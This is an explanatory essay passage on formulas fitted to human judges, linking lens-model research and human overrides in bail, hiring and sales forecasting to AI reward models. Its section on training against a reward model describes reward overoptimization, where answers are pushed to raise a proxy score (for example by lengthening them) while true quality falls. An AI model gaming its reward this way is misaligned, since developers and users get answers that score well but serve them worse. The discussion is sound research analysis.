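Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than either. In three of the four tasks with a figure in the last column, equal weights also beat weights fitted to real outcomes, because a small sample gives unreliable estimates of the best weights. The exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right. If two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the first one double and a formula that counts the second one double still correlate at 0.80.

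This result makes Goldberg's less impressive. The formulas fitted to judges worked mainly because they consistently weighted each cue in a sensible direction, and the judges' particular weights contributed little. But someone still had to know which cues to include and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes considered this the experts' real skill.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers did better than the formulas fitted to their judgments. When Goldberg rescaled some heavily skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers. Whether a formula beats the person can therefore depend on how the researcher codes the cues. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities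 alone classified 48 correctly.

Equal weights can also help when there is no criterion. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping a person from shooting back, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they settled on three dimensions: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The choice was made with equal weights because the policymakers could not agree on any others. The chosen bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. Outcome data could not have determined how much an injury should count, so the policymakers had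 to supply the goal, but they did not have to judge each bullet holistically.

### Later studies of consistency

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected the terms of the lens model equation from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 version, the judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the accuracy of formulas fitted to them averaged 0.64. The average judge was fairly consistent (R_s = 0.80) and weighed the cues fairly well (G = 0.81), but C averaged only 0.05. At these average values, a judge would need a C of about 0.35 to match the formula.

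Judges contributed more when they had to find or interpret the cues themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those cases, compared with 0.03 when researchers gave them the cues as numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that these judges used information missing from the researchers' formulas. Replacing judges also helped less when they were experienced or had a chance to learn the task. Judges improved most when someone told them how the cues related to the outcomes. Learning only the outcome after each judgment did not measurably help, which suggests that the feedback in Kahneman and Klein's second condition has to be very informative.

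Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at realistic tasks in which judges received no feedback. Formulas fitted to the judges were more accurate than the judges themselves in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but the uncertainty is large enough that Kaufmann and Wittmann do not regard this difference as clearly established. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the formulas gained nothing. When clinicians estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots, they beat their own formulas by 0.14 and 0.17. Students beat theirs by 0.19 on the same kind of task, so expertise was probably not the reason.

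Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, ran a harsher test in hiring, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the same seven ratings in other ways and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

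| Method of combining the seven ratings | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for every candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for these same candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

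At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as a procedure that changed its weights at random from one candidate to the next. Yu and Kuncel drew 10,000 sets of random weights and applied each set consistently to all the candidates in a sample. These consistent random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of the draws at Company A and in every draw at Company B. The psychologists may have known more about the candidates than the seven ratings captured, but this did not make up for their inconsistency. Every formula in the table still depended on the psychologists' ratings of the seven dimensions.

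### A reward model is a formula fitted to evaluators

Whenever a prompt has no single correct answer, AI developers face the situation Goldberg described, and the reward model is their version of his formula. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two answers' scores, r_A − r_B, into the probability that an evaluator prefers A.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes the usual way to fit the reward model. The loss for each pair of answers is −ln P, where P is the probability that the equation gives to the evaluator's actual choice, and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total loss over all pairs. If the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training mostly corrects the pairs that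 the model ranks wrongly.

A reward model corresponds closely to Goldberg's formulas, with evaluators in place of clinicians, the text of the answer in place of the 11 scores, and fitted parameters in place of the 11 weights. Both give the same input the same score every time, even if the people whose judgments they were fitted to would not.

Developers usually pool the choices of many evaluators, and Goldberg also tested pooled judgments. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula could not improve on it. Goldberg still saw a use for such a formula, because having 29 people judge every case is very expensive. Similarly, a reward model's main advantage over a large panel of evaluators is that it can score millions of answers during training,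 which no panel could do.

Unlike these earlier formulas, a reward model has to find its own cues. A clinician's formula used 11 numbers that test designers already considered relevant, and Dawes's researchers decided by hand whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. A reward model works from the raw text and can learn that evaluators dislike a subtle error or an evasive answer. It can also learn to reward any feature that tends to accompany chosen answers, whether or not it makes them better.

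### How often evaluators agree

Two people choosing between two texts at random would agree half the time. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with the hired evaluators on 77% of pairs and with one another on 73%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowdworkers who compared the assistant's answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 81% agreement between human judges, excluding ties.

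These agreement rates limit how well any reward model can predict a single evaluator's choice. If a share p of evaluators prefers answer A, two of them picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% corresponds to p ≈ 0.84 if all pairs of answers are equally hard to judge. Even a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would then match an individual evaluator only 84% of the time, and less often if some pairs were harder than others. The remaining mismatches would come from disagreement among evaluators rather than a fault in the reward model.

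Agreement rates do not show why people disagree. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) gives a version of the lens model equation that approximates the correlation between two judges as G R_s1 R_s2, where G is now the match between the two judges' formulas, and R_s1 and R_s2 are their consistencies. Two evaluators who weigh everything identically but each have a consistency of 0.7 have a correlation of only 0.49. Two perfectly consistent evaluators who want different things can have the same correlation. Telling these cases apart requires showing the same evaluator the same answers twice.

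Kahneman and his co-authors count a judge's stable differences from colleagues as a kind of noise. Doherty and colleagues object that such differences often reflect goals, values and experience, and may be honest differences of opinion. This matters for a pooled reward model because the Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. If 60 of 100 evaluators firmly prefer a short answer and 40 firmly prefer a long one, the short answer scores 0.4 points higher. The scores would be the same if all 100 evaluators were wavering and each had a 60% chance of choosing the short answer. Pooling removes noise when evaluators are wavering, but it overrides the preferences of 40 people when the disagreement is firm.

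### Noise averages out and shared bias stays

Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some information, a formula that simulates them will also weight it wrongly. Evaluators of AI answers share other biases besides a liking for length and agreement. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite a study in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

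Suppose each evaluator's score for an answer is its quality plus half its length plus random noise. Quality and length are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. One evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.53 with quality. Averaging nine evaluators raises the correlation to 0.82, but adding more can't raise it above 0.89, because they all favour longer answers. A bias that raised every answer's score by the same amount would do no harm, because it would cancel out in r_A − r_B, so the harmful biases are those that favour some answers over others.

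### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Older research gives reason to doubt that a developer could avoid such biases by asking people what they care about and building the reward from their replies. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 40 members of a university's faculty assigned salaries to anonymous colleagues and also stated how much each factor should count. For all 40, weights fitted to the salaries they had assigned predicted their further decisions better than the weights they had stated. People do have some insight into their own habits, though. When 11 accounting students tried to identify their own fitted weights among those of 40 students, seven succeeded.

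Chen and colleagues examined the same question for AI answers in October 2026, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening prompt, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

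Length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly related to the scores as text measures designed to capture the seven attributes. People who gave an attribute high priority did not give higher scores to answers that did well on the matching text measure, but they did favour answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. So people's stated priorities were related to their scores, and part of the apparent gap between the two may arise because qualities like creativity are hard to measure from text.

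People who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave less weight to length in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who wanted longer answers gave it more. Their general priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. So asking people about concrete features seems more useful than asking whether they value helpfulness, which almost everyone does.

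Fitting a separate formula to each person barely helped. Personal information raised the accuracy of predicted choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model for everybody raised it by 1.11 points. Participants did differ in stable ways, especially about length, but half of them had held six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate their individual weights well. Chen and colleagues cite similar results from other work. *LiteraryTaste* (2025) found that 60 readers' stated reading preferences were of limited use for predicting which of two creative texts they would choose. *PRISM-X*, a 2026 follow-up to the conversation study, brought back 530 of its participants and found only marginal gains from training on one person's choices instead of everyone's.

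### Training answers against the formula

A reward model stops resembling a formula fitted to clinicians once developers use it to train a language model. Training changes the language model's answers to raise the reward, whereas nobody trained the patients in Meehl's sample to score high on a psychologist's formula. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what the developer wants.

In the example with length, a reward model fitted to a very large group of evaluators has a high correlation with quality, 0.89. Suppose training can make answers longer by four standard deviations, and each standard deviation lowers quality by 0.1 points. The reward then rises by 4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.6 points while quality falls by 0.4. The correlation came from answers in which length and quality varied independently, so it is a poor guide to answers that training has lengthened.

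Stiennon and colleagues had already found both the benefit and the danger of training on human judgments in 2020. Their measured alternative to human judgment was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. They trained a reward model on evaluators' comparisons of summaries and used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. People preferred this model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

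Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE with the reward model directly, by generating many summaries of each post and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when they selected by ROUGE. ROUGE is perfectly consistent, but it scores word overlap with a reference summary, and the evaluators could recognize a good summary that used different words. Human judgment should have overridden ROUGE here because ROUGE was a poor proxy for quality. But when they trained harder against the reward model, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, even though the predicted reward kept rising.

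Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality with people at every step would have been too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the evaluators. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, optimized answers against the smaller ones and checked the results with the gold model. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

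R(d) = d (α − βd)

with α and β depending on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d (α − β ln d). Both rise at first, because α dominates while d is small, and eventually fall.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the first curve peaks at d = α / (2β) = 2, where the gain in gold score is 1. This corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives d ≈ 3.2 and a gain of only 0.66, although the smaller reward model scores the selected answer higher. In the experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance, so in this setting it worked much like stopping earlier.

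The experiment may understate the problem with human evaluators. The gold model was correct by definition, so the curves fell only because the smaller models failed to copy it. Human evaluators also share biases, which would add to that error.

Oprea and Bâra's survey of later work reports that combining several reward models, or averaging their parameters, makes the reward more reliable on unfamiliar answers, though training can still exploit the blind spots that remain. Researchers have also become less willing to judge a reward model only by how often it predicts evaluators' choices, because high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not guarantee good answers after training.

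Their own experiments show that even predicting evaluators' choices is hard. They fitted ten language models to Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between an assistant's answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74. Adding four explicit features (the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. A feature such as length could improve the prediction either because longer answers were more useful or because evaluators were biased towards them. Making the feature explicit lets a developer look for that bias. But removing all influence of length would go too far, because some of Chen and colleagues' participants asked for longer answers and rewarded them.

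## Bail judges, hiring managers and sales forecasters who can overrule a formula

Most of the experts in Meehl's studies made their predictions separately from the formula. In courts and companies, a person more often sees the formula's output and then makes the final decision. Overriding the formula for exceptions like the broken leg helps only if people pick the right cases. Economists have used records from bail courts, hiring offices and sales departments to find out how often they do.

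### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses New York City data to compare judges' decisions with a machine-learning model's.

Burgess knew how all the men in his study had behaved, because Illinois had released every one of them. Bail is harder to study. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so nobody learns whether jail was necessary. The outcomes are selectively observed, meaning that the judge's decision determines which ones researchers can see. A researcher could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but this can make the model look better than it is. Suppose a judge jails a man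 for threatening a witness, and the court's data do not include the threat. The model would release him, and the researcher would estimate his behaviour from men who had threatened nobody, and so count the judge's good decision as a mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by relying on the fact that cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The two groups are alike on average. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90, have the model pick the ten it rates riskiest for jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. All of these people were released, so the researcher knows how they behaved. If fewer of the model's 80 commit crimes, the lenient judge and the model together have chosen better than the strict judge.

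In one policy simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This matters because judges may have cared about violent crime in particular or racial inequality, not only the total number of crimes. These results still rest on some assumptions, because a model that re-ranks all defendants will release some whom the judges jailed.

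### Overrides in one city's bail court

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who can reject an algorithm's recommendation. The judges receive a risk report on each defendant. A points system uses facts such as age and previous arrests to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again. The report recommends jail for anyone with a 6 on the second score and release for everyone else. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

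A judge can override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer defendants, even if they agree about who is riskier, or because they disagree about who is riskier. Only the second kind of override tests the judge's ability to predict, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 83% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being stricter performs as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

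The estimates again rely on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For each cutoff on the risk score, Angelova and colleagues took all defendants at or below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants that judge released. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate of the whole group. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often had to be extended only slightly.

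On average, the judges' overrides made their decisions less accurate. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of all judges did worse than a lottery would have.

The comparison with a lottery is less certain. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% for those they jailed, suggesting that they tended to jail the safer defendants. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two points higher, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 21%, and the judges would have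 done better than a lottery. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Courthouse News reports a lower figure from Ashesh Rambachan's study of New York City, which found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The two results are compatible because Rambachan's figure is a minimum, and because a judge can be less accurate than an algorithm without making systematic mistakes if the judge's errors follow no pattern.

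### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who would do well. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, the only statistically significant effect of any background characteristic. Performance was fairly stable over time. After allowing for sampling error, judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64.

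To find out why some judges did better than others, Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs, much as Goldberg had fitted formulas to clinicians. The models of the better and the weaker judges performed almost identically, slightly below the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their models, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Misconduct among the people whom the weaker judges released was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm, and the judges' predictable use of the algorithm's inputs accounts for only 0.7 of those points. So the two groups differed mainly in how they responded to information that the algorithm did not use.

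The risk report contained some of this information, along with the charges and warnings from the officer who prepared it. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived outside the state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release defendants the officer had warned about, although these warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

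Events in unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain. But a drop of this kind is noise, because another person's arrest should not affect a defendant's chance of release.

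The judges had little opportunity to gather information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. An expert who can examine a person or inspect a piece of work may have more to add. The division into better and weaker judges was also loose. Angelova and colleagues called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some "high-skill" judges probably did worse than the algorithm too.

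Stable differences between judges suggest that a court could track their results and give more discretion to those who improve on the algorithm. This would take a lot of data. The average judge decided about 600 cases over the three and a half years, and Angelova and colleagues still consider most individual estimates too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably.

### Exceptions to a job test

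Hoffman, Kahn and Li asked whether hiring managers choose their exceptions any better in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015). They followed 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service work, comparable to data entry or call-centre jobs. Over time, the firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating alongside the résumé and interview, and could hire whomever they preferred.

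The main outcome was how long workers stayed, which mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed just over 25% longer, even though managers could ignore it.

A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. Hoffman and colleagues calculated the exception rate by dividing the number of such pairs by the largest number possible in the same pool of applicants. Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill, three green applicants and two yellow ones. Hiring one of each colour leaves two green applicants unhired, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would leave three green ones unhired, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 exceptions, the most possible. The exception rate is therefore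 2/6, or one third. The average rate was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with jobs that lasted about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. The test also lengthened jobs less where managers often overruled it, by about 9% at locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, compared with about 26% at locations with an average rate.

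Hoffman and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. The data do not record declined offers, so a manager may have hired a yellow applicant because the green ones turned the job down. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The green applicants in a particular pool may also have been unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is clearer for applicants passed over in favour of a red one. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants about 12% longer.

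Managers who made many exceptions don't seem to have been choosing faster workers over ones who would stay. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, the workers they hired were no more productive. The study was not an experiment, since nobody told some managers to make exceptions and others not to. But the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so bad management probably doesn't explain why those workers left. Managers who made many exceptions did worse overall, though some of their exceptions may have been good. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

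### Adjusting sales forecasts

A sales planner can change a forecast by any amount, whereas a judge can only agree or disagree with a recommendation to release, so researchers can check whether large corrections to forecasts work better than small ones. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In each company, software produced a first forecast and planners then adjusted it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to improve accuracy than upward ones.

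*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes how four British-based companies adjusted their forecasts: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, and the food company adjusted 91%. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

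Fildes and Goodwin attribute the effect of size to planners' reasons for making adjustments. Senior managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong, so planners usually make one only when they have reliable information about an important event that the software cannot predict. They often make small adjustments because they read meaning into random movements in sales or want to show that they have done something. This supports Grove and Meehl's advice to make exceptions only for strong reasons, and it shows that people can sometimes recognize such reasons.

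Upward adjustments were often too optimistic, and planners may have picked up this optimism from colleagues in sales and marketing. Outside the retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that allowing only downward adjustments would have lowered the average percentage error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it would probably help less with new forecasts, and they consider a complete ban on upward adjustments unrealistic for most companies.

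Whether upward or downward overrides do harm depends on what people want. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model that recommended which products to stock. For the company's own stores, only 7% of their overrides were downward. For independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less, the figure was 37%, and these overrides made decisions worse because the managers often rejected products that would probably have sold. An organisation therefore can't always trust downward corrections and has to find out whether its own people tend to override upward or downward.

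### A fixed blend of model and manager

People who can overrule a formula decide in each case how much weight to give it. An organisation can instead ask for a person's forecast and combine it with the formula's, using weights set in advance. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tried this in five business forecasting situations in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). The combination beat both the model alone and the manager alone in every situation. On average, it raised R², the share of variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09 over the better of the two, a 16% improvement that implies a rise from about 0.56 to about 0.65. They also assessed the simplest version, which weights the model and the manager equally.

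The average of a model's forecast and a manager's can be more accurate than either one because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 700, the manager forecasts 540 and the company sells 600. The model is 100 too high and the manager is 60 too low, but their average is 620, which is 20 too high. If both forecasts are too high, the average is better than the worse forecast but not as good as the better one.

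The formula for combining two unbiased forecasts also shows when equal weights are good enough. Let the model's typical error be 1, the manager's be k ≥ 1, and the correlation between their errors be r. The average beats the model if its error variance, (1 + k² + 2rk) / 4, is less than 1, which simplifies to k² + 2rk < 3. The table gives the largest k for which this holds.

| Correlation of errors | Largest error for the manager, as a multiple of the model's |
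|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |

A manager whose errors are independent of the model's can be 70% less accurate than the model and still improve the average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the manager has to be almost as accurate as the model.

This helps explain why Blattberg and Hoch's managers added more than Goldberg's psychologists. The psychologists had only the test scores that the formula used, whereas a manager may have heard about a competitor's plans or a coming promotion that is missing from the database. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) tests whether doctors have such extra information, and organisations can test their own experts in the same way.

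Averaging a model's forecast with an expert's can help even when the expert is biased. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* studies this for product sales by splitting an expert's forecast into a part that a formula fitted to the expert could reproduce and a part that comes from unobserved intuition. Averaging with the model halves the expert's bias, along with everything else in the expert's forecast. Suppose both forecasts have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the model is unbiased and the expert is 0.5 too high on average. The model's mean squared error is 1 and the expert's is 1.25. The average has a bias of 0.25 and a noise variance of 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.25² + 0.5 ≈ 0.56.

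A fixed blend also limits the damage from poor adjustments. In the example of the planner who raised a forecast from 600 to 650 when sales were 580, weighting the software and the planner equally would give a forecast of 625 and an error of 45 instead of 70. But the blend reduces good corrections by the same proportion. If the planner knows that a customer has placed an extra order for 400 units and raises the forecast to 1,000, the blended forecast is only 800, which leaves out half of the confirmed order.

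A company can handle such cases by also setting a second rule in advance that gives full weight to the planner's judgment for certain documented events. To apply it, the company has to record the reasons for each adjustment. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies kept such records, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

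The person should also give a forecast before seeing the formula's. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows it expects less blame if things go wrong. Whatever the reason, a judgment that moves towards the formula has errors more like the formula's, and the table shows how quickly this reduces the benefit of averaging.

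### Experiments with people and AI

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as judging whether a review was fake, and results were significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text.

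Adding the AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. This fits the evidence from bail and hiring, where the formula was usually the better predictor and people made the results worse by overruling it. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

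The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the average describes older AI systems. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, which would put more combinations in the group where people tended to reduce performance. But in most of the experiments, the person decided how to use the AI's answer, so the results are weak evidence against a fixed blend, in which nobody decides case by case whom to trust.

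### Other goals, and rules that people will use

Overrides that look like errors may serve a goal that the measure leaves out. Fildes and Goodwin found that planners' upward adjustments at the retailer raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and that 83% of these adjustments were too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners wanted enough stock to cover all but the most extreme demand, so they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 even if they expected to sell 500. It was therefore unfair to score them on expected sales.

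But the planners had not shown they were good at their own task either, because they had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable or checked whether their adjustments led to too much or too little stock. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting separately for the costs of overstocking and understocking. The company could then check the forecast against sales and discuss the costs openly.

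In the bail study, the measure was much closer to the real goal, because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the less accurate judges were pursuing other aims. The results were similar when they counted only violent crimes or only missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a trade-off between accuracy and fairness does not explain the poor predictions. The same evidence would be weaker in sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once.

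Discretion can also make people more willing to use a formula. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect model. People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference, which suggests that having some control mattered more to them than the amount.

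Suppose a formula has an average error of 10 and people working alone have an average error of 15. If only 40% of people accept the formula when they cannot change it, the average error is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13. If adjustments raise the formula's error to 11 but 75% of people use it, the overall average still falls, to 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 15 = 12. A tight limit on adjustments limits the added error, but it would also have blocked the large, well-informed corrections that helped most in the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied.

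## Emergency-room triage: testing whether an expert knows more than the formula

An expert who is less accurate than a formula may still know something that would improve it, as the weights for combining two signals showed. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that comparing accuracy is not enough to decide whether to automate a decision. They test whether the expert's decisions still predict the outcome among cases with identical recorded data. Their test addresses the same question as C in the lens model equation, but does not assume that the best formula is linear.

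### The bleeding score and the physicians

When a patient arrives with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel, an emergency physician has to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps with this decision by adding up points for blood urea, haemoglobin (adjusted for sex), blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting. The total runs from 0 to 23, and according to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score does not include blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask about them.

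Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted a patient as having come to harm if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

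| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Harmed patients admitted | Unharmed patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who came to harm. The physicians accepted many needless admissions to avoid this, so their low accuracy is a poor measure of how much they knew.

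### Swapping decisions between identical patients

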